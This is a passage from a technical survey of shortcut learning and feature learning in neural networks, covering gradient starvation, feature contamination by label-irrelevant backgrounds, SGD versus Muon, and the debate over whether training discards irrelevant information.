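Starvation can be partial. If colour always matches the label (a = 1), the two weights in the linear model grow in the fixed ratio b_c to b_s. Shape then supplies b_s²/(b_c² + b_s²) of the output, one fifth in the example, however long training lasts. The classifier follows colour whenever the two conflict, but it still gives the redundant shape feature some weight. By contrast, in Morwani and colleagues' result, a network in the rich regime puts all its weight on one input.

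### How long the shortcut lasts

In the example, colour's contribution peaks just before time 10, when the majority examples' effect on the shortcut weight has become so weak that the 5% of examples in the minority balance it. The shortcut weight then shrinks while the core weight keeps growing, and at about time 22 the classifier starts to get minority examples right.

The shortcut's influence then fades very slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyzed this stage for the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy once outputs are large. The core contribution grows only with the logarithm of time, while the shortcut's levels off near ½ log(a/(1 − a)), or 1.47 in the example. For shape to contribute ten times as much as colour, C must reach 14.7, which takes almost six million units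 of time. Until then, an unusually vivid colour in a new image could still change the answer.

To look for the same effect in non-linear networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced set of images and copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Copies add no new examples, so they leave the margin-maximising classifier unchanged and change only how training proceeds. Networks trained on the copied set relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the balanced set.

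In a slightly larger linear model, the core feature may never outweigh a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input, the core feature, was the label itself. Another was a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random numbers. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier fitted every training example. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it did not.

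The classifier had handled the hundred or so minority examples by memorising their random numbers. Suppose its weights on the random inputs are the sum of the minority examples' random numbers, with each example's numbers multiplied by the sign of its label. When a minority example's random numbers are multiplied by these weights, its own term in the sum moves the output by about 298 units towards the correct label. On a majority example, the random products mostly cancel. A small multiple of these weights is therefore enough to correct the minority, and the shortcut is so large in the input that a small weight on it is enough to handle the majority.

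Puli and colleagues proved that the margin-maximising classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the minority is small enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough random inputs. Training approaches that classifier, so training for longer does not help. They also proved that if there are fewer inputs than training examples, the only linear classifier that favours the correct label by the same margin on every training example uses the core feature alone. They therefore designed loss functions that penalise outputs above a threshold, which reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

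### A shortcut to XOR

None of these linear models has to construct a feature from its inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a network that does. Each example is a list of d numbers, all −1 or +1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂

which is XOR for inputs of −1 and +1. The shortcut x₃, which needs no combining, equals the label with probability a, and the other d − 3 numbers are random.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and small random initial weights. It trains both layers together on cross-entropy, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Training passes through three phases, whose lengths are given here up to constant factors, with η for the learning rate and θ for the size of the initial weights:

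| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d) / (η√d) | In each hidden unit, the weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The weights on x₃ grow exponentially until the output follows x₃ |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The weights on x₃ grow more slowly, and XOR learning nearly stops |

Once the signs match, the output weight and the weight on x₃ reinforce each other, because a larger value of either strengthens the gradient on the other. In the first two phases, the part of each unit's weights that detects XOR can also grow exponentially, but it starts far behind because the initial push on it is smaller by a factor of about √d. In phase II, gradient starvation sets in, and most of the growth in the XOR part shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ), where γ is the average output in favour of the correct label on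 majority examples.

The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−k) for some large constant k, training ends with

- accuracy on majority examples of at least 1 − d^(−k)
- accuracy on minority examples of at most d^(−k).

So the network gets nearly every minority example wrong after training on about d times a power of log d examples. Earlier work had shown that roughly this many are enough for such a network to learn XOR when no shortcut is present. If the initial weights are extremely small, the theorem gives the same result with far more examples.

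The theorem requires an extreme correlation: the minority's share of the data, 1 − a, must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. In phase II, the weight on x₃ changes at a rate proportional to

a − ψ(γ)

where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) is roughly the network's confidence in the correct label on majority examples. The weight grows while that confidence is below a and shrinks once it is above. The proof needs growth to continue until the end of training, when the confidence is about 1 − 1/log d, so a has to be closer to 1 than that. If the minority keeps a constant share, the weight on x₃ eventually starts to fall and XOR has a chance to recover.

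Simulations and a simplified calculation provide preliminary evidence that networks then learn XOR but keep the shortcut. With 100 inputs, ten hidden units and a 10% minority, the shortcut grew and XOR stayed suppressed. With larger minorities, the weights on x₃ rose and then fell, and several units learned XOR around step 500. The network had split into subnetworks, in which units with large XOR weights had small weights on x₃ and vice versa. More units learned XOR when the minority was larger.

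For a single hidden unit whose weight on x₃ has stopped growing, the calculation gives the time at which its XOR weight catches up. With an initial XOR weight of 0.01, this is about 13 units of time for a 10% minority, 59 for 1% and 400 for 0.1%. A rarer minority therefore greatly delays the core feature but does not prevent it from being learned. The calculation does not explain the split, because a single unit cannot form subnetworks.

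### Two subnetworks in other tasks

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already found separate subnetworks in networks with 100 hidden units. In their main test, the core feature was the parity of ten inputs and the shortcut was the parity of four others, and the two agreed 90% of the time. Some units specialised in the shortcut early and stayed that way, while others later developed large weights on the core inputs.

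They also calculated how much the shortcut slows the core feature. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, so that its confidence equals a, and the rest of the network still outputs about zero. The probability of the wrong label is then 1 − a on the majority and a on the minority, which averages to 2a(1 − a). At the start of training it was ½, so the gradient on the core weights has fallen to

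4a(1 − a)

of what it would be without the shortcut. That is 19% when a is 0.95 and 4% when it is 0.99. The networks nevertheless learned the core parity perfectly in the end, even at 99% agreement. This does not contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which covers a fixed length of training and lets the minority vanish as d grows.

Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning considerably. The delay changed little as agreement increased up to a threshold, then rose steeply. One likely reason for the threshold, according to Qiu and colleagues, is that a shortcut with low agreement gives a weaker initial gradient than the core feature, so the network does not learn it first.

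When agreement was high, the shortcut remained decodable from the last hidden layer long after the network had learned the core feature. At about 60% agreement, it became less decodable as the core feature took over. One reason the shortcut persists is that keeping it reduces the training loss as long as the core contribution is finite, so gradient descent does not push the network to remove it. With 95% agreement, the shortcut contribution that minimises the loss is log 19 = 2.94 when the core contributes nothing. As the core contribution grows, this optimum falls, but only towards half that value (1.47, as in the linear model).

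Networks do not always learn the shortcut first and the core feature later. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which add together one input, the product of two inputs, the product of three, and so on, so a network can learn them in stages. When the shortcut had seven stages and the core feature had fourteen, networks learned both at the same time. Several methods for reducing shortcut reliance stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong as the minority. On the staircase task, the examples these methods picked out overlapped poorly with the real minority.

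In networks trained on photographs joined to handwritten digits, the researchers could not sort units by their input weights, so they fitted the output layer once to the core feature and once to the shortcut. Few units had large weights both times. This suggests that the two features are also largely separate in image networks, though only in the last hidden layer.

### The effect of the optimiser

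The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which uses small random batches, with Muon, a newer optimiser that several groups use for language models. The update to a layer's weights is a matrix, which can be split into steps of different sizes in independent directions. SGD takes the largest steps in the directions with the largest gradients, while Muon rescales the steps to be about equally large in every direction.

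The difference is large in a two-layer linear network. Each feature's contribution is a product of weights in the two layers, so under gradient descent it grows exponentially from a small start, at a rate set by the feature's strength. If the rates are in the ratio 1 to 1.8, as in the earlier example, the weaker feature has grown only 46-fold by the time the stronger has grown 1,000-fold. Gradient descent therefore learns such features one at a time, strongest first. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes the weaker ones first, because their contributions don't have to grow as much.

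Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small image network on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. In training, the digit's shape and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. For testing, the researchers removed the pixel or moved it to the position for a different digit. At the pixel's standard intensity, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the shape when the two conflicted, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. SGD also gave better peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, but Muon overtook it as the researchers made the training pixel brighter.

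A possible explanation from the linear theory is that SGD learns the stronger feature first. While the pixel is faint, the digit is stronger, so SGD picks up the pixel late. Once the pixel is bright, SGD learns it first, which holds back learning of the digit, whereas Muon goes on learning both. The experiment shows that either optimizer can do better when shortcuts are present, whereas earlier studies had concluded that SGD does worse than Muon because it prefers simple features. The comparison used each network's best accuracy at any point in training, and someone without pixel-free images would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy.

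### Features with no link to the label

In these models, all the competing features predict the label. Starvation can explain how much a network learns about shape when colour is also predictive, but it doesn't apply to a task-irrelevant feature, which has no gradient signal to reduce. When colour is random in the linear model (a = 0.5), the gradient on the colour weight starts at zero and stays there, consistent with the tangent-kernel argument.

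The models contain random inputs, but only as background. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the weights on the d − 3 random inputs stay close to their initial size. Puli and colleagues' classifier does give weight to random inputs, but it uses them to memorise a finite training set. A non-linear network might still pick up a random colour, since a hidden unit that helps detect shape can also respond to colour.

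## Theory: why non-linear networks can pick up features that predict nothing

In a linear model that separates triangles from squares, a random colour gets no weight because triangles push the colour weight up as hard as squares push it down. A ReLU unit can upset this balance. When its output on an example is zero, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so only examples that give it a positive output change its weights. A unit with a positive output on most triangles and few squares therefore gets nearly all the upward pushes and hardly any of the downward ones.

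Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, used this effect to explain why networks fail when the background of their inputs changes. They proved that a network can come to depend on a background that never predicted the label. The usual explanation is that the background was a spurious feature, meaning that it did predict the label in training.

### The data and the network

Each input in their model is a sum of d₀ features. Feature j is a direction in the input, mⱼ, at right angles to all the others, and it has a random strength zⱼ between 0 and 1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Core features take the sign of the label, and background features do not:

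x = Σ_core y zⱼ mⱼ + Σ_background zⱼ mⱼ

If triangles are labeled +1 and squares −1, a core feature of strength 0.7 contributes +0.7 for a triangle and −0.7 for a square. A background feature of strength 0.7 contributes +0.7 for both. All the strengths are independent, so the background features are task-irrelevant in the strict sense. They can't act as suppressors either, because they don't disturb the measurement of any core feature.

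The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, without biases (the constants that units usually add to their weighted sums). Each output weight is randomly set to +1/m or −1/m and stays fixed, while SGD with weight decay trains the hidden weights. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where f(x) is the network's output. It is zero when the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. For the test, the researchers reverse the background by drawing its strengths from between −1 and 0, and leave the core features unchanged.

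### One hidden unit by hand

When a unit with a positive output weight fires, it counts as evidence for "triangle". If it fires on an example that still has some loss, as every example does early in training, gradient descent changes the unit's weight on background feature j in proportion to y × zⱼ.

Suppose the unit fires on 95% of triangles and 5% of squares, and the background feature has a mean strength of 0.5. Triangles are half of the data, so they push the weight up by 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.2375 on average. Squares push it down by 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0125, so the net push is 0.225 upward. This is only the leading term, because it ignores the slight effect of this one feature on whether the unit fires.

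A core feature enters as y zⱼ, so its push is y × y zⱼ = zⱼ, which is positive for both classes, and the two amounts add up to 0.25. A linear unit responds to every example, so its background pushes are 0.25 up and 0.25 down, and they cancel.

| Unit | Push on a core weight | Push on a background weight |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fires on 95% of triangles and 5% of squares | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| ReLU, fires on 50% of triangles and 50% of squares | 0.25 | 0 |
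| Linear | 0.5 | 0 |

So the ReLU unit's background weight grows 90% as fast as its core weight, although the background feature predicts nothing.

The background also lowers the training loss. Because the unit fires almost only on triangles, a stronger background raises the "triangle" score almost only when the answer is "triangle". This gives the network no information about the label, but it makes correct answers more confident, which lowers the hinge loss until it reaches zero. The earlier tangent-kernel argument left out this effect because it used only the background strength zⱼ, which has no overlap with the labels. The product y zⱼ does overlap with them, and a unit that already responds mostly to one class computes something close to that product.

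### The four theorems

The example assumes that the unit already responds more strongly to triangles. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on activation asymmetry shows how this difference arises. At the start of training, a fixed share of the units happen to respond positively, on average, to the class that their output weight supports. Training on the core features strengthens that response and weakens the response to the other class. After about m/(η√d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, these units fire on almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Here η is the learning rate and d is the number of inputs.

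By the theorem on learned features, the background weights of these units have built up after about m/(ηd₀) steps. Each weight is only of order 1/d₀, but the contributions of many features add up. The total background contribution and the core contribution to a unit's input are then both of constant size, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires d to exceed roughly d₀², so that the random initial weights, about 1/√d, are too small to matter.

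The background weights become positive in both the "triangle" units and the "square" units. Training pushes each weight in proportion to its feature's mean strength, so it mainly strengthens the units' response to one weighted sum of all the background features. This may not make any single background feature easier to decode. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the network uses the background than that training enhances the representation of each background feature.

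According to the theorem on risk, the loss approaches zero on new examples like those in training, but stays constant up to logarithmic factors when the background is reversed. To see why, suppose the worked unit has 32 core features and 32 background features, all with the same mean strength. On triangles, the background then contributes 0.9 times as much as the core features. Reversing the background cuts the unit's input from 1.9 to 0.1 times the core contribution, which is about 5% of the original input.

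However, the input is still positive, so the unit still pushes the output toward "triangle", though only slightly. The theorem covers the loss but doesn't establish how many answers change. In the theoretical model, core features outnumber background features by a factor of about log d₀, so the core features might usually still determine the answer. The bound also allows the loss to shrink slowly as the number of features grows. The end of the proof is also brief. It shows that reversing the background lowers the output, but the loss rises only where the output falls below 1, and the proof does not calculate how often that happens.

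The theorem on linear networks replaces the ReLU units with linear units and keeps everything else the same. The background weights then never rise much above their initial size, provided the classes are balanced. If 80% of the examples were triangles, a linear unit's background weight would get a push of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, because an always-positive background can help the network favour the more common class.

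Simulations with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 hidden units agree with the theory. The background weights grew and the loss on reversed backgrounds stayed high in the ReLU network, but not in the linear one. The researchers tracked the weights themselves, so these simulations show the mechanism directly. The ReLU result also held with three other non-linear functions (GELU, sigmoid and tanh), in networks with biases and trainable output weights, using the AdamW optimiser and a core feature that no linear rule could use. It held too when the network had to predict the strengths of the core features instead of a label.

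### Background features with mean zero

The push on the worked unit's background weight is 0.45 times the feature's mean strength, so the leading term disappears if the mean is zero. Any remaining push comes from weights the network already has on the feature. If those weights are all zero, the feature doesn't affect which units fire or which examples still have loss, so positive and negative strengths cancel exactly.

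If the unit already has a small weight w on the feature, it fires slightly more often when w zⱼ is positive. When many features contribute to the unit's input, the remaining push is approximately

w × (σ²/s) × ½[φ(r₊) − φ(r₋)]

where σ² is the variance of the feature and s is the standard deviation of the unit's input within a class. The numbers r₊ and r₋ are the unit's mean inputs on triangles and squares, divided by s, and φ is the height of the bell curve. For firing rates of 95% and 5%, r₊ and r₋ are 1.645 and −1.645. The curve has the same height at both, so this push is zero as well. For rates of 60% and 5%, it is 0.14wσ²/s, and an existing weight grows. For 95% and 40%, it is −0.14wσ²/s, and the weight shrinks. Training can therefore amplify a random initial weight but can't create one from nothing. Nor does it give the weights a common sign, so their effects on the output should largely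 cancel.

A feature with a positive mean is a constant plus a fluctuation, and the constant acts as a bias. For the unit in the worked example, an actual bias term would get a push of 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and each background weight gets that push multiplied by its feature's mean. Adding biases did not prevent contamination in the simulations because the unit learns the bias and the background weights together.

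Subtracting the training mean from each input should therefore remove the main cause of contamination, but rescaling the inputs without centring them should not. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, analyzed data much like Zhang and colleagues', with patterns at right angles to each other and background patterns independent of the label, but they centred the inputs before training. They proved that a two-layer network trained on hinge loss can reach an arbitrarily small error. This result is consistent with centring preventing contamination but does not prove that it does, because the theorem covers only new examples from the training distribution, on which Zhang and colleagues' contaminated network also does well. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations kept the training strengths between 0 and 1, so they do not test the effect of centring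 either.

In a deep network, centring the pixels may not prevent contamination. The output of a ReLU unit is never negative, so a hidden unit that responds to the background has a positive mean even if every pixel has mean zero. The next layer then receives the kind of background feature that causes contamination, unless the network centres its hidden activations too.

### Proofs that irrelevant weights shrink

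Other proofs seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) also studied two-layer networks, including ReLU networks, trained with weight decay. In their model, the d inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The target depends on the input only through k directions, which span what they call the principal subspace. They proved that the hidden weights converge to this subspace, so the weights on all irrelevant directions approach zero.

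The proof starts from a formula for the gradient. Let W be the table of hidden weights, with one row per unit, and let U be the table of the k relevant directions. Averaged over the data, the gradient is

(H + λI)W + DU

where λ is the strength of weight decay, I is the identity matrix, and H and D are tables of numbers that depend on the current weights. DU contains only relevant directions. In an irrelevant direction, the gradient therefore comes entirely from weights that the units already have in that direction, as in the mean-zero calculation above. H can make those weights grow, but if λ is large enough, they shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

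With SGD on one new example at a time, the irrelevant part of each unit's weights falls to about √(d/T), up to constant factors, where d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples. For 1,000 inputs and 100,000 examples, this is 0.1, compared with about 1 at the start.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features in training | Strengths between 0 and 1, so the mean is positive | Bell curve with mean zero |
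| Push on an irrelevant weight that is zero | Positive, once the unit prefers one class | None |
| Effect of weight decay | Limits the weight | Shrinks the weight towards zero |
| Result | Background weights grow | Irrelevant weights vanish |

The means of the irrelevant features explain most of the difference. Weight decay pulls on a weight in proportion to its size. If a feature's mean is nonzero, the push on its weight is constant, and the weight settles where the pull balances the push. In the worked unit, the background weight settles at 0.225/(mλ) and, if the firing rates stay the same, the core weights settle at 0.25/(mλ), so stronger decay shrinks both without changing their ratio. If the mean is zero, the push is also proportional to the weight, so strong enough decay exceeds it at every weight size.

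Raising the weight decay λ does not necessarily stop the background weights from growing. For ReLU units, the result of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues requires λ to be at least about 0.97/m. In the result of Zhang and colleagues, the background weights still grow with λ as large as the order of d₀/m^1.01, which can be far above 1/m.

Some weight decay is still necessary for irrelevant weights to vanish. When Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues switched it off in a simulation with two inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the weights did not converge to the relevant direction. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows the same effect in a simple case where some directions never occur in the training data. The error has zero gradient in those directions, so the first-layer weights there shrink only through decay. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization*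 (2026) proves that without decay, weights outside the directions in which training moves stay at their initial size.

However, weight decay does not have to continue throughout training. In the training schedule used in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026), units aligned with the target first grow under weight decay while the others shrink. Decay then stops, and the aligned units finish fitting the target while the others stay small.

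These results don't carry over directly to correlated input features. According to *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025), one full-batch gradient step on inputs with an uneven covariance can favour a direction poorly aligned with the relevant one, even with many examples. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) shows that correcting the gradient for the covariance can help. But a feature correlated with the relevant one also predicts the label, so giving it weight is a different problem from contamination.

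### The weights at the end of training

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a general rule for how much weight a trained network gives each feature. For every training example, they measure how sensitive the output is to each input of a layer. They multiply these sensitivities in pairs and average over the examples, which gives a matrix called the average gradient outer product. They conjecture that this matrix is proportional to WᵀW, where W now holds the layer's weights. If so, a layer weights each feature roughly in proportion to that feature's influence on the output.

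The proof of the rule covers only special cases in which layers train one at a time, but the empirical support is broader. The correlation between the two matrices was above 0.97 in the first layer for four tasks on photographs of faces, and its median was above 0.85 across 121 tasks on tabular data.

The rule gives weight to features that influence the network's output, even if they are irrelevant to the task. In a contaminated network, the background influences the output, so it gets weight. The rule also doesn't favour the intended feature over a spurious one. In a network trained to detect lipstick, both matrices picked out the eyes. Replacing everyone's eyes with one person's cut accuracy by 27 percentage points, while replacing the lips cut it by under 4.

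In another test, the researchers trained new networks on only the 2% of pixels with the largest weights. Accuracy consistently improved, so the discarded pixels had reduced the original networks' accuracy overall. Coincidences in a finite training set could explain this just as well as contamination.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an exact rule for networks that have finished training with weight decay. At that point the gradient of the loss and the pull of decay cancel. Multiplying this balance by the weights gives, for a feature xⱼ that enters the first layer,

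Σₖ wₖⱼ² = −(1/λ) × average of xⱼ ∂ℓ/∂xⱼ

where wₖⱼ is unit k's weight on the feature and ℓ is the loss on one training example. The right-hand side measures how much the average loss would fall if the feature became slightly stronger in every example. A feature keeps weight only if strengthening it would help.

This rule is consistent with both earlier results. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a stronger background raises the output of the active units, which mostly support the correct label. This lowers the loss, so the background keeps its weight even after training. An independent feature with mean zero only adds noise to the output, at least if the output responds to it linearly. Noise cannot lower the average hinge, cross-entropy or squared-error loss, so the feature's weights must be zero.

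Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which their rule holds but Radhakrishnan and colleagues' rule fails almost completely. However, Boix-Adsera and colleagues' rule applies only at convergence, which can take a very long time. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, where the learning rate and weight decay were both 0.001, decay alone takes about a million steps to reduce a weight to 37% of its size.

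### Contamination in image networks

CLIP is an image network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that a simple classifier on top of CLIP's representations works unusually well on new kinds of images, such as sketches. They trained new networks of the same design, called students, to reproduce CLIP's representations of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labeled collection. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested it on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on five sets of unusual images.

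| Design | Ordinary images: CLIP | Ordinary images: student | Unusual images: CLIP | Unusual images: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images also tend to do better on unusual ones. After adjusting for this, the students closed only about half of the gap between standard networks and CLIP. The ResNet students matched CLIP on ordinary images, so their shortfall was not simply a failure to copy it. The vision transformer (ViT) student did worse than CLIP on ordinary images too, as did the students on two other collections, one of wildlife photographs and one of pictures in several styles, which makes those results harder to interpret.

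This experiment is consistent with contamination but does not show it. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because any correlations in CLIP's representations should affect the student equally. But the student has to compute those representations from pixels, and it may learn spurious pixel patterns that predict CLIP's output on ImageNet photographs but not on sketches. CLIP also trained on far more varied images than its students did, which could explain some of the gap.

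The students' hidden units did show signs of the mechanism. They responded more selectively to particular classes than units in untrained networks did, and they became less selective on unusual images. However, part of this pattern has little to do with training, because units in the later blocks of the ResNet and throughout the vision transformer already fired much more often for some classes than for others before training. Heat maps also showed that the main object had less effect on a student's answer when the style of the picture changed. Contamination would have this effect, but so would reliance on spurious details of style.

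A more controlled experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers added brick-red padding to the training images, so the red carried no information about the class. They trained one 32-layer ResNet on the padded images and another on the originals, then generated pictures of the patterns that units in a late layer responded to. The two networks' pictures had clearly different colours. This suggests that deep networks can learn an uninformative colour, although single-colour padding is nearly constant, which makes it a particularly easy case for the mechanism. The researchers did not measure how well the colour could be decoded before and after training, or whether changing it altered the networks' answers.

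Zhang and colleagues conjecture that CLIP is robust for a related reason. They think training on sufficiently diverse data makes irrelevant features linear in the representation rather than removing them. The background then lies along its own directions, which a classifier can ignore. Their preliminary evidence comes from tests on pictures in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Linear probes trained to identify the style made errors on 0.06% and 0.19% of images with two versions of CLIP, and on 1.02% with a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on every style except sketches. At naming the objects in sketches, the two versions of CLIP scored 91.6% and 85.7%, and the ResNet-50 scored 76.5%.

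The conjecture fits these numbers, but the networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that linearity is the cause, and the probe could identify style almost perfectly in the standard network too. The numbers are better evidence that CLIP's robustness does not come from discarding style, since style was even easier to decode from CLIP.

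## Does training discard irrelevant information?

Zhang and colleagues' conjecture about CLIP contrasts with an older theory that networks generalise well because they discard irrelevant information, and that most of training consists of discarding it. If the theory is right, training suppresses irrelevant features until even the best possible probe has trouble decoding them.

### The information bottleneck

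The theory measures information in bits. The mutual information between an input X and a hidden layer T, written I(X; T), is the average number of bits that the layer's activations reveal about the input. If an image can have ten equally likely colours, knowing the colour is worth log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. A layer whose activations settle the colour holds all 3.3 bits, and one that responds in the same way to every colour holds none. An ideal layer keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and as little else as possible, so it minimises

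I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. The term "information bottleneck" refers to this trade-off.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities in small networks during training. Each input was one of 4,096 possible patterns of 12 yes/no values, so specifying it took 12 bits. The label depended only on which of 64 groups the pattern belonged to. Specifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so at least half of the information in the input was irrelevant. The hidden units used tanh, a non-linear function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

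They found that training had two phases. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand passes, they lost information about the input, while mostly keeping or increasing their information about the label. In networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed information about the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of SGD. Early in training, the average gradient was much larger than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 passes through the training data, the variation dominated, and the weights wandered almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this wandering erases information the task does not require.

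### The effect of the bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019) and again found compression. But when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, even when they estimated the information another way.

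A single hidden unit is enough to see why. Let it compute h = tanh(wx), where x comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. With the same 30 bins, the estimated information about x is:

| Weight w | Estimated information |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits |

As the weight grows, most activations fall into the two end bins, and the estimate drops towards the one bit that gives the sign of x. The unit loses no information, though, because anyone who knows h exactly can recover x by inverting the tanh and dividing by w. The true mutual information is infinite at every weight in the table. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive activations over more bins.

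The binned estimate still measures how much information about the input would remain if the activations were slightly blurred. But the networks don't blur their activations, and the amount of compression measured depends on how much blurring the researcher assumes.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in the training updates causes compression. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every step used the whole training set, which removes that randomness. The shift from steady to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted, so compression did not guarantee good generalisation.

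The original authors disputed these criticisms during the paper's public review, and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) again reports two phases, using a different estimator. But a better estimator can't settle the disagreement, which is partly about which noise to assume. The evidence against a universal compression phase is strong, since changing the non-linear function is enough to remove the phase.

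Total information about the input doesn't show whether a layer discards irrelevant information, because the layer can gain relevant information faster than it loses the rest. Saxe and colleagues measured relevant and irrelevant information separately in a linear network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Total information showed no compression. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones, so this compression did not happen in a separate later phase.

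This result also depends on assuming that the layer is noisy. If an irrelevant input enters a layer with strength g, and both the input and the noise have variance one, the layer holds ½ log₂(1 + g²) bits about the input. Reducing g from 1 to 0.1 cuts this from 0.5 bits to 0.007. Without the noise, a probe could still recover the input perfectly at g = 0.1 by multiplying the activation by ten.

### A classifier that keeps everything

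Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image network that cannot discard information before its final step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

b and a + F(b)

where F is a small trainable network. Anyone who has the output can compute F(b), subtract it and get a back. If a is 3, b is 2 and F squares its input, the block outputs 2 and 7, and subtracting 2² from 7 gives 3. This works even though squaring itself cannot be undone, since 2 and −2 have the same square. The original image is therefore recoverable from every hidden layer. Only the last step, which averages over positions and computes the class scores, loses information.

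On ImageNet, one version had an error rate of 24.7%, the same as a standard ResNet, but it used seven times as many weights. Another version had about as many weights as ordinary networks, and each of its layers held exactly as many numbers as the image. Its error rate was 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for a similar network without the constraint.

A network can therefore classify well without discarding information along the way. Ordinary networks may still discard some. Many include max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations, and earlier researchers had found it hard to reconstruct images from ordinary networks' hidden layers.

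Jacobsen and colleagues also found that their network moved images of the same class closer together from layer to layer, shrinking the differences within a class without erasing them. Some differences became so small that recovering them requires very precise activations, so a probe with limited precision could miss information that is still there.

### Deleting information or moving it aside

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) distinguishes two ways a network can stop irrelevant information from reaching its output. In representational compression, a layer deletes the information, so nothing downstream can recover it. In readout compression, the layer keeps the information in directions that the output weights don't pass on.

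Two hidden units are enough to show the difference. Let s be +1 for triangles and −1 for squares, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the output be the average of the two units. One network has the representation (s, s), and the other has (s + c, s − c):

| Image | Colour deleted | Colour moved aside | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Blue triangle | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 1 |
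| Red square | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) | −1 |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −1 |

The output depends only on the representation's component along (1, 1). In the second network, repainting a triangle moves its representation from (2, 0) to (0, 2). This change is perpendicular to (1, 1), so the output stays the same. Half the difference between the units still gives the colour exactly, but no probe can recover the colour from the first network.

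In intermediate cases, such as the representation (s + 0.01c, s − 0.01c), a precise probe can recover colour perfectly, but slight noise in the activations would hide it. Saxe and colleagues measured this kind of compression, which is a matter of degree, in their linear network.

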